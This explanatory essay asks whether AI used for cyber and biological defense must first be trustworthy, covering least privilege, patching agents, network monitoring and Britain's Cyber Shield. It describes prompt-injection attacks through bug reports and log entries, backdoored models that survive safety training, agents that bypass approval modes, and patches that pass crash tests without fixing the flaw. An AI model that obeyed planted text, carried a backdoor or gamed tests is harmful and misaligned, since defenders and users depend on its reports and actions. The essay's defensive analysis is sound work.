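# Whether AI-Enabled Cyber and Biological Defenses Require Trustworthy AI Systems

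## The argument that AI-based defense depends on trustworthy AI

Cyber defense protects computers, networks and software from intruders. Biological defense protects people from infectious disease, whether natural, leaked from a laboratory or spread by an attacker. AI systems now find and repair software flaws, watch networks for break-ins, and help scientists spot new pathogens and design vaccines. This work often requires giving an AI system sensitive information or powers, such as the source code of a hospital's records system or the right to disconnect machines from a network. An AI that makes errors or takes orders from the wrong person can then harm the people it is meant to protect. Some writers on AI risk conclude that AI must be made trustworthy before it is used for defense. Others expect AI to strengthen the world's defenses well before anyone has made it trustworthy.

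### Defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration means speeding up technologies that protect people, ahead of those that help attackers. The idea became widely known through *My techno-optimism* (2023) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. The essay answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in praise of technology and markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he thought that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone would not lead progress in the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or "differential". The last refers to differential technology development, an older proposal from the effective altruism movement to favor protective technologies over dangerous ones.

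People on both sides of a bitter argument about AI welcomed the essay. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought it might be the only text that both Andreessen and a social media account devoted to warnings about AI had ever shared with approval. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, later opened a program for companies building defensive technology.

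Many of Buterin's examples involve ordinary technology. In cybersecurity, he pointed to the web browser, which runs programs in a sandbox where they cannot reach arbitrary files on the computer. The gradual move of everyday software into the browser has therefore made users safer without requiring them to judge which programs are trustworthy. For biology, his sequel *d/acc* (2025) describes a hypothetical pandemic threat in 2042. Air filters are already in wide use, and pocket air testers are updated to detect the new virus within about a day of its sequencing. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Together with the filters, these precautions push transmission below one new case per infected person, and the outbreak is over two months later. AI appears in the scenario mostly as an assistant on people's own devices that directs them to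 restaurants with clean air.

Buterin wanted technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'", so he also preferred defenses that people can run locally. A sandbox or an air filter fits that aim well. The term has since broadened. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* describes defensive acceleration (def/acc) as the deliberate use of advanced AI to improve safety and security. In that version AI is the main instrument, so the program depends on the trust in AI that it was meant to avoid.

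### The argument, premise by premise

Different writers have supplied different parts of the case for caution. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A defense strong enough to withstand attackers who have AI will itself need powerful AI.
2. That AI can do its work only with wide access to data or wide authority to act.
3. Access or authority in the hands of an untrustworthy system is a route to harm.
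4. So alignment must come first, alignment being the property of an AI system that it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when unobserved.

The claim that defense needs powerful AI rests partly on speed. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a think-tank report, if defenders rely mainly on human-speed workflows, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. The claim also rests on a symmetry between attack and defense. A short forum post, *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, holds that to keep off misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) indefinitely, a defending AI needs broadly all of its opponent's capabilities. Both sides need the same understanding of how systems work, and both have to search for weaknesses, which is why a reformed hacker can make a good security engineer. If so,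 weak AI cannot defend against strong AI. In biology, defenders may need more than equal capabilities. Moulange reports a RAND analysis in which four of five asymmetries favor the attacker. For example, pathogens spread by themselves while vaccines need factories, and an attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans while the defender must prepare for all of them.

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* acknowledges that it does not argue its thesis well, and it supplies a good counterexample. An attacker has to show that a weakness exists, while a defender has to show that none does, but the defender's task has shortcuts. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, can rule out whole categories of flaw without anyone finding the individual flaws. An air filter similarly catches airborne particles regardless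 of which pathogen they carry. AI may well help build such barriers, but it need not operate them afterwards. The premise therefore looks stronger for defenses that respond to an attack move by move than for those that block a type of attack in advance.

The premise about access has plenty of practical support. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes defensive AI as autonomous agents embedded among other AI agents. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes growing pressure to loosen the limits organizations now place on what data an AI can see and which actions it can take. An AI that analyzes intelligence well is more useful with more data, and one that is good at cyber operations is most effective with direct access to the internet. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the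 limit on what these systems can do.

Still, an AI that is more useful with access is not necessarily useless without it. An AI may be allowed to read data, propose a change, write a change, or act on the world without approval, with each step giving it more authority. An AI that finds a flaw and proposes a repair has often done the hardest part of the work, and a person can do the rest. This causes delay, which may do more harm than a mistaken response would when an attack unfolds in seconds. Whether this premise is true therefore depends on the defense.

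AI used in a defense becomes a privileged part of what an adversary can attack, as the blog post *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* points out. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) adds that the more powerful a defensive AI is, the more its own alignment matters. But that privileged access leads to harm only if nothing stops a bad output before it does damage. The same paper describes a fictional misaligned AI that passes every alignment test before release, but is exposed by cyber defenses and outside monitoring before it can consolidate its position. An invented scenario is little evidence that real monitors would succeed, but it shows what someone who rejects the harm premise is counting on.

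One can even accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) quotes the opposing view from Leahy and colleagues, who see an "ordering error" in plans to use AI for alignment research, because people would need aligned AI before they could use it safely and effectively. Carlsmith answers that there may be a "sweet spot", a window of capability in which AI systems are strong enough to improve security radically but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions in place. These systems could harden the world's software and speed up diagnostics and vaccines, and the added security would make it safer to use the next, stronger generation. He concedes that the window may not exist, or may pass too quickly to be useful. His test also addresses only catastrophe on the largest scale, and an AI far too weak to disempower humanity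 could still wreck the hospital network it guards.

Others weigh the risks and go ahead. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the US Defense Department accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Trust in computer security

Security engineers distinguish between trusted and trustworthy systems. A system is trusted if its failure would break its users' security, and trustworthy if there is good reason to expect that it will not fail. For example, an app that holds all of a person's passwords is trusted, even if a careless programmer wrote it. When a trusted system is not trustworthy, its users can try to improve it or change their setup so that less depends on it. Much of computer security takes the second approach, which the argument for putting alignment first leaves out.

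The parts of a system that must all work correctly for it to be secure make up its trusted computing base, which engineers try to keep small. *My techno-optimism* gives the example of some phones' separate security chip, in effect a much smaller operating system that stays protected even if an attacker takes over the rest of the phone. A cryptocurrency wallet that keeps its secret keys in the chip need not rely on the phone's other software to keep them secret. Giving an AI agent administrator rights enlarges the base by adding a neural network with up to trillions of learned parameters, whose behavior, as CNAS stresses, engineers cannot work out by inspecting code.

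*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the rule of least privilege: a program should get only the permissions its task requires. A program that counts visitors to a website should be able to read only the visit log, so that a flaw in the counter cannot expose the company's customer database. Two terms in the paper's glossary also fit AI well. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A hospital would want roughly this if it let another company's AI search patient records for signs of an outbreak.

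Moulange argues for a "principle of more privilege", under which defenders would get the newest AI models first. A government laboratory could follow this principle and still apply the principle of least privilege to the AI itself, by giving its scientists the best model available but allowing that model access to very little.

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, showed a limit of least privilege with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into machine code) had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote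 the bills. According to a University of Texas lecture on the paper, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the system, and it used the system's authority for the user's request.

Nobody had tampered with the compiler, and each of its permissions had a purpose. An AI agent that reads email from strangers and can also change firewall settings has much the same weakness. Attackers exploit it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the AI reads so that it follows them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket for access to one particular object. The compiler would have had to open the debugging file with the user's ticket, and the user had none for the billing file. Designers can apply the same remedy to the tools an AI agent uses. The model itself is harder to fix because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

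### Four ways an AI can fail a defender

"Untrustworthy" covers several conditions that call for different remedies. The most ordinary is that the AI makes mistakes. Defensive systems made mistakes long before they included language models. CNAS cites a 1991 case in which a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let a Scud through, killing 28 American soldiers. Such mistakes are not deliberate, and a second system built differently by a different team will catch many of them. A more capable AI should also make fewer.

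An outsider can also hijack the AI through prompt injection or by breaking into the machine it runs on. The attacker can then choose where the AI fails, so a low average error rate offers little protection.

The AI's maker may also have corrupted it before the defender received it. The usual worry is a backdoor, hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. In an experiment that CNAS describes, researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built models with backdoors. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the backdoors survived further safety training.

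Finally, the AI may have goals of its own, and only this is misalignment in the strict sense. CNAS describes an agent trained to cross obstacle courses to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge. No test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal. Greater capability makes such a fault worse because the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

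These conditions can look alike from the outside, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools help against both compromised and misaligned models. The distinction still matters to the argument because anyone who relies completely on an AI needs much more than alignment. An aligned model can misread a network log or obey a forged instruction that it mistakes for one from its user. A model with a backdoor may even be doing what its developer intends, if the developer is the defender's enemy.

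### Four questions to ask of a defense

How much trust a defense demands depends on details that the general argument leaves out. Four questions draw them out.

- What authority does the AI hold? A system that only proposes changes can mislead people, while one that acts without approval can do damage before anyone looks.
- Can someone check its output without redoing the work or relying on the same AI? A small program can check a mathematical proof. A report that an AI found no intruders is much harder to check, since the reader might have to search the whole network again.
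- Can someone reverse its actions? An engineer can restore a firewall setting in minutes, but nobody can call back leaked patient records.
- Who is the adversary? A criminal gang might try to hijack the defending model, and a hostile state might have supplied it. If the adversary is itself a misaligned AI, there is the further worry that the defending model shares its aims and quietly sabotages the defense.

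## AI that patches software and the write access it needs

Repairing software is one of the defensive jobs that AI already does well, and most of the work requires little authority. An AI can find a flaw, write a patch (a change that removes it) and test the patch on a private copy of the code. Only the steps near the end require the power to change the software people run. A person usually holds that power, but AI now finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them.

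### From discovery to installation

A flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, illustrates why AI that patches software needs write access. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *PATCHBENCH* that mruby has a compiler and a virtual machine, which carries out the instructions the compiler produces. When a program calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments (the values it hands over), the compiler passes them one by one. It packs 15 or more into a single list. In one kind of assignment, a counting error made the compiler pass 15 arguments individually. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have accessed. Such reads can crash a program or leak secrets from its memory.

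To find this flaw today, an AI would need to read mruby's source code, which is open source, and run the program in an isolated environment. Its report would include a proof of concept, an input that crashes the program, which anyone can run to confirm the crash. Checking that the AI reported everything it found is much harder, but defenders can search the same code with other models and with fuzzers, programs that test software with many generated inputs. The findings also need protection, since a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company records a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which commits the company to the details before it reveals them.

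The next step is triage, in which someone decides whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether a fix already exists. The AI can only propose answers. When Anthropic's own models find flaws in open-source projects, the company or an outside security firm normally reproduces the problem before writing to the maintainers, the people who look after the project. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated as serious, and had confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. Errors at this stage mostly waste maintainers' time. Projects can now also sign up for Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which sends them reports that no human has reviewed. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data,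 rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner.

To write the patch, the AI needs an editable copy of the code. A test program then builds the patched version, feeds it the proof of concept again and runs the project's own tests. None of this changes the official code. The AI should not be able to edit the tests, or it could pass them by changing them.

An AI first needs authority to change the official code when a patch is ready to merge. Most repair tools leave merging to a person. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, for example, puts each patch on a branch (a parallel version of the code), where a developer inspects the changes before accepting them. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues likewise found that defensive agents in the research literature often need human approval, while offensive ones act more freely.

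A setting that seems to require approval may not do so. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 sensitive outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading stored passwords, and identifies which ones coding agents could bring about alone. OpenAI's agent Codex could bring about 53% of them in the modes that require approval, and all of them in its Full Access mode. In another agent, OpenCode, the planning mode blocks the ordinary way of editing files but leaves the agent a command line, where it can still edit them. The planning mode and the normal mode allowed the same 537 outcomes. A project that wants human approval for every merge would do better to enforce it on the server that holds the official code, where the agent's settings have no effect.

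After the merge, a build server turns the source code into a finished program and signs it with a secret key, which lets users' machines confirm where the update came from. An AI that writes patches needs no access to the server or the key. With that access, it could alter the program after the human review. Hackers altered a program from the software company SolarWinds this way in 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers received it with a genuine signature.

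The new version still has to reach everyone who uses mruby, including companies that build it into their products. Firms that package open-source software do some of this work. Red Hat's Lightwell project, for example, had remediated 400 flaws by October 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). Finally, an administrator or an automatic updater installs the update and restarts the program. An AI that installed updates would act directly on live machines. Careful administrators update a few machines first and restore the old version if something breaks, but this cannot recover data that a sabotaged update has already sent out.

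### Repair without people

AI systems can already complete every step before merging a patch without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year competition that ended in 2025. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs and scored systems on finding and patching them. Teams could not intervene after submitting their systems (*PatchIsland*, 2026). *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Full autonomy carried little risk here because a bad patch lowered a team's score but harmed no users.

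All seven finalists published their code, but their systems were hard to use after the competition because the cloud infrastructure they depended on had shut down. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) moved the first-place system, Atlantis, to a setup that others can run. Atlantis then found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a repair agent called CodeMender, and OpenAI announced one called Aardvark. At launch, Google's researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch before sending it to a project, and Aardvark attached proposed patches to its findings for developers to review. Xu and colleagues credit both systems with patches good enough for projects to accept, but note that outsiders cannot examine the designs because they are proprietary. Specialized designs may matter less than they once did. Xu and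 colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, repaired 16 of 19 Java flaws from the competition, while the best purpose-built system repaired 13.

### How often the patches are right

Rerunning the proof of concept is the simplest way to test a patch, but the mruby flaw shows why it is not enough. Its human developers corrected the miscount in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the program had crashed, to make sure the value was a list. The crash stopped, so the patch passed. But the compiler still sent loose arguments, and other parts of the virtual machine, such as the array-slicing code, could still read the wrong memory. If the first loose argument was itself a list, the program accepted it as the full set of arguments and computed a wrong answer without an error message.

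Shen and colleagues built a benchmark called PatchBench to measure how common such patches are. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects in C or C++, the languages behind many memory errors. Agents tend to patch the functions named in a crash report, so the researchers chose old flaws that should be fixed elsewhere. They also suspected that agents were remembering published fixes. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. The researchers therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it, which cut the share of near-copies almost to zero.

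A patch had to pass two sets of checks. For the security checks, fuzzers generated variants of the crashing input, and the patched program had to handle all of them without crashing. The semantic checks tested whether the program still worked correctly. On harmless inputs, it had to avoid new memory errors and produce the same output as a correctly patched version, and it had to keep passing the project's own tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved, meaning that its patch passed both sets.

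| Agent and model | Original crash test | Security | Semantic | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (AIxCC) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
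| Buttercup (AIxCC) | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck (AIxCC) | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

The three best agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time but solved only a little over half of the tasks. Averaged over all 11 agents, the crash test inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83. It also ranked agents inaccurately, placing GPT-5 fourth when it was eighth by tasks solved. All the agents failed on the same 67 tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

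About half of the best agent's failed patches that had passed the crash test resembled the one for mruby, adding a check near the crash without fixing the cause. Some agents removed a flaw by deleting the feature that contained it. Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, a tool for analyzing network traffic, by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections. A defender who installed that patch would have a safer program but would lose that information.

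The researchers deliberately picked difficult flaws, so agents should do better on ordinary ones. But when the researchers read the patches that had passed every check, they found that about 7% of those from Codex and Atlantis left part of the cause unrepaired. They also cite a study of the AIxCC flaws in which 16% to 38% of the patches from Claude Code and the Atlantis team were wrong, although the patches could pass all the automatic checks. PatchBench's most revealing check compares the patched program's output with that of a correct patch, which a defender with a new flaw does not have. The defender can compare it with the unpatched program's output instead, but this is less reliable because a correct repair may be meant to change the output.

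The results will probably improve as models do. Using the same OpenHands software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2% of the tasks, compared with 42.3% for the older GPT-5.

### Bug reports written by attackers

The failures on PatchBench were unintentional, but a repair agent may also read bug reports, which anyone can submit on many open-source projects. An attacker without write access to the code can therefore try to manipulate an agent that has it. This is the confused deputy problem from Hardy's story about the compiler and the billing file, except that the attacker can now use plain English to persuade the program.

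The experiments in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) produced 51 harmful patches. The projects' test suites clearly caught 12. Four more caused extra test failures, but within the normal range for those unreliable tests, and the other 35 caused no new failures. The tests clearly caught seven of the 14 patches from reports meant to make the agent undo an old security fix. They caught none of the patches from reports that targeted the automated system that builds and tests the code.

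An attacker can also trick the agent into adding a vulnerability while it fixes a real bug. The method in *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) adds misleading details, such as a false requirement or error trace, to a genuine bug report. The agent's patch fixes the bug, so it passes the tests for that bug, but it also adds a branch of code that contains a vulnerability.

The figure of 35 in 51 leaves out the attempts in which the agent wrote nothing harmful, so it is not the attackers' overall success rate. It does show that passing the tests is weak evidence against sabotage, because tests check that the program does what it should, and sabotage usually adds something else. A person reading the patch might question why a repair to date formatting opens a network connection, but a volunteer reading the fortieth patch of the week could miss it.

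### The pressure to drop human review

In Project Glasswing, AI has found software flaws far faster than people have patched them. Selected organizations use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their own software, and Anthropic itself scans open-source projects. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, partly because many of the reports were recent. Each patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

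By November 2 the total had grown to 37,966 possible flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 5,087 to 680 projects. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the story, counted just 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 patched flaws. VulnCheck's figure is lower because it covers only flaws that a separate public ledger marks as fixed. Even 629 is only about 12% of the flaws reported. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a patch is added to the project's code, so the figure doesn't measure how many users are safe.

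Companies repair their own software much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the volunteers and coordinated disclosure that open-source repairs usually involve. An AI that writes more patches will not help these volunteers much if they still have to read every one. Better reports may help. Cornelißen's own small scanning project checks every finding before sending it, and by the project's count, maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported.

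Meanwhile, attackers are getting faster. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described a program called exploit_agent, which they had found on an attacker's exposed server. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the program compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, works out what the patch repaired, writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) and runs it with no human involved. Two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind. After two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers were disclosed, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. A few days later, a campaign that probably used AI hit hundreds of organizations.

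Anthropic has responded by giving software makers less time to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) shortens the wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. Anthropic is making the change because other people with AI are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

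exploit_agent needs a published patch to work from, so it threatens people who have not yet installed the patch. Faster installation would protect them, but letting AI merge its own patches would not, because that only skips a review that takes place before publication. While a patch is still private, the danger comes from attackers who find the flaw themselves or already know about it. Open-source patches are less private, since a fix may appear in public code before the release that contains it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that AI agents can turn such public clues into exploits, and his call for faster patches and releases.

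A hasty patch can also make things worse. The agent's patch for mruby would have shown attackers where to look while leaving the code for array slices vulnerable.

### When skipping review pays

A rough calculation shows how much trust it takes to skip review. Let *p* be the chance per day that someone exploits the flaw, *T* the number of days that review adds, and *L* the loss if someone does. Waiting for review then costs about *p·T·L*. Skipping it has two costs of its own. With probability *q* the patch contains a mistake that review would have caught, which does damage *D*. With probability *m* it contains sabotage that review would have caught, which does damage *S*. The sabotage might come from a misleading bug report, a backdoor in the model or a misaligned AI. Skipping review pays if

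*p·T·L > q·D + m·S*

Suppose, for illustration, that the daily chance of exploitation is 1%, review takes 14 days and an attack would cost $1 million. Waiting for review then costs $140,000 on average. If 20% of patches contain a mistake that costs $200,000, skipping review costs an average of $40,000 in mistakes, which leaves $100,000 to cover sabotage. If a sabotaged patch would do $100 million of damage because it ends up on thousands of companies' machines, the break-even value of *m* is 0.001. For skipping review to be worthwhile, the AI has to be trustworthy enough that fewer than one patch in 1,000 contains sabotage.

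If the project limits what the AI can write to, so that sabotage could do only $1 million of damage, the break-even value rises to 0.1, or one patch in ten. Greater urgency raises it much less. If sabotage could still do $100 million of damage, doubling the daily chance of exploitation raises the break-even value to 0.0024.

The stricter threshold is also harder to verify. To be 95% confident that an AI sabotages fewer than one in ten patches, a project would need about 30 patches in a row that careful reviewers had found clean. For fewer than one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. Even that record would do little to rule out a backdoor or an attacker who waits for a valuable target, because the earlier patches would not resemble the sabotaged one.

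Assuming that review takes fourteen days favors skipping it, because the two weeks Anthropic reports cover the whole repair, not just the review. With the same figures, skipping a review that takes less than four days loses money even if the AI would never sabotage anything, because its mistakes alone cost more than the delay. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, which would shorten that four-day break-even time, but they won't necessarily be less likely to contain a backdoor.

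A second AI could review the patch in minutes. Codex already has a mode in which another model approves sensitive actions instead of the user, and Chen and colleagues count as many outcomes that need two parties in this mode as when the user approves the actions. But the same bug report may mislead two similar models. A second AI is more useful against sabotage if a different company trained it and it sees only the code and the patch, not the bug report.

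Restricting which files the AI may edit is also not enough to limit the damage. In a program written in C, every part usually runs with the permissions of the whole, so a sabotaged patch to the image decoder can read whatever the program can read. What the patched code can access must also be restricted while the program runs. A browser that decodes images in a sandbox comes fairly close to the $1 million case, but a server that decodes them in the same process that handles its customers' passwords does not, even if the AI can edit only the image decoder.

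## AI that watches networks and responds to attacks

Patching closes holes before attackers use them. Detection and response deal with attackers who get in anyway, often with a stolen password. An AI doing this work reads records of what people and machines do on a network, and may also be able to cut them off. A patch can wait for a reviewer, but cutting off a machine takes effect at once, even if someone is using it.

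### From collecting logs to cutting off machines

Suppose an attacker with a hospital billing clerk's stolen password signs in from abroad at night and starts copying files from a server. Each step leaves entries in logs, the records that computers and network equipment keep of their activity.

Ordinary software can collect the logs in one place, so an AI that analyzes them only needs permission to read them. But it has to read almost all of them, and they contain sensitive information. Logs show who contacts whom, and sometimes they include passwords that people typed into the username box by mistake. The AI's analysis can also be sensitive, because it could help an intruder. For example, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a guide from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, suggests having AI study log samples to find what an intruder could do without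 setting off an alert.

The next job is to rank the alerts, since detection tools usually raise far more than analysts can investigate. The guide describes a security team whose AI combines records from accounts, devices and networks and passes on the most important incidents. Over time, the team comes to trust the AI to suppress false alarms. The AI cannot change anything on the network, but it determines which alerts people see. If it wrongly dismisses the alerts about the clerk's account, nobody investigates them, and nothing breaks to reveal the mistake. Analysts can recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, but they will often miss an intrusion. If they recheck 1% and the intruder set off 50 alerts, they have about a 40% chance of seeing any of them. Staged attacks are a better test because the team knows what the AI should have found.

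To investigate, the AI looks up what else the clerk's account did and builds a timeline. This should require only read access, but the tools often allow more. A remote console that can list the programs running on a laptop can usually also stop them or delete files. A defender who wants a read-only AI has to give it tools that can only read.

The first step in responding to an attack is to contain it. Isolating a laptop blocks its network connections, usually except for one to the security team. Revoking the clerk's account ends the attacker's session and makes the stolen password useless, and a firewall can block traffic to the attacker's server. The AI can propose these steps to a person or carry them out itself. The same choice comes up during recovery, where the Australian Signals Directorate accepts some automation but wants a person to approve anything destructive or irreversible, such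 as rolling back data.

### Evidence written by the attacker

A detection AI has to read a lot of text that attackers wrote. Web servers, for example, typically log a description that each visitor's browser sends, and a visitor can put any words there. Attackers also choose their file names and the text of their emails. They can therefore attempt prompt injection without gaining access to the AI. An attacker might use a log entry to claim that the night's activity is an authorized security test and tell the AI to close the alert.

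If the AI can only read and report, a successful injection leads to a missed intrusion or a false alarm. If it can also isolate machines, the attacker could turn it into another confused deputy that uses the hospital's authority for the attacker's purposes. For example, planted evidence could cause the AI to classify the hospital's backup server as infected and disconnect it shortly before the attacker encrypts the patient records.

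Filters can catch some of these messages. But in August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organizations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent, because attackers can bypass them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It is safer to separate reading the logs from acting on them. One model reads the logs and can pass on only the name of a machine and a verdict from a short fixed list. An ordinary program, which never receives the attacker's text, then applies rules that no log entry can change, such as never isolating the backup server and never isolating more than five machines an hour without approval. An attacker can still deceive the model into returning a wrong verdict, but the rules limit the damage.

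### Containment that causes the outage

Even an accurate AI that no attacker is deceiving will often cut off the wrong person, because attacks are rare. Suppose it checks 100,000 sign-ins a day, 10 of which come from attackers. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. That gives about 100 false alarms for 9 real attacks, so if the AI locks every account it flags, more than nine in ten of the people it locks out will be innocent. Asking them for a second proof of identity instead would take a few seconds and still stop many attackers who have only a password, but there is no equally mild way to isolate a server.

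The clearest precedent for security software causing a widespread outage is the CrowdStrike failure of July 19, 2024, which involved no AI decision. The security company sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks, and Windows machines around the world crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

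CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 input fields, while Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch did no harm until the July update checked that field and Falcon read past the end of the list. The error resembles the one in mruby, except that Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid read can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike had a program for checking such updates, but it also assumed there would be 21 values.

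CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. Some had chosen to receive new versions of Falcon late, as a precaution, but that setting did not cover detection rules. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most machines that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took about ten days to bring back 99% of the crashed machines.

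An AI that contains attacks would need high privileges on every machine and frequent updates, much like CrowdStrike's Falcon. If thousands of organizations use the same model, a bad update or misjudgment could hit them all at once. CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. The same precautions would suit an AI responder, but they would delay its protection against new attacks.

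### Britain's Cyber Shield

Britain nevertheless plans to use AI agents for this work on a national scale. In July 2026 the NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a plan for a "Cyber Shield" to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes paired agents controlled by the organizations that own them. Red agents would probe systems for weaknesses, as human testers do now, and blue agents would defend them in real time.

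The NCSC's stated reason is that attackers with AI can do in minutes what once took weeks, and that fully autonomous attacks will follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

The plan's six functions require very different amounts of authority. Scanning British networks for exposed flaws only requires reading, and the NCSC already does it in some form. In other functions, agents would share what they learn across organizations and block malicious domains nationwide. Fully autonomous repair does not yet exist. The NCSC wants agents that users can trust to make "safe, reliable and significant real-time changes", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, but it admits that parts of the plan need significant research first. It also calls the system "sovereign" while expecting help from the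 leading AI companies, so it is unclear whose models the system would run on.

Letting agents both share threat reports and block domains could be risky. If an attacker plants a log entry that causes one hospital's agent to report a payment company's domain as malicious, and other agents accept the report and block the domain, shops across the country could be unable to take card payments. Having a person check the report would prevent this, though it would slow the response somewhat. A list of domains that no agent may block would also prevent it, if the list included the payment company.

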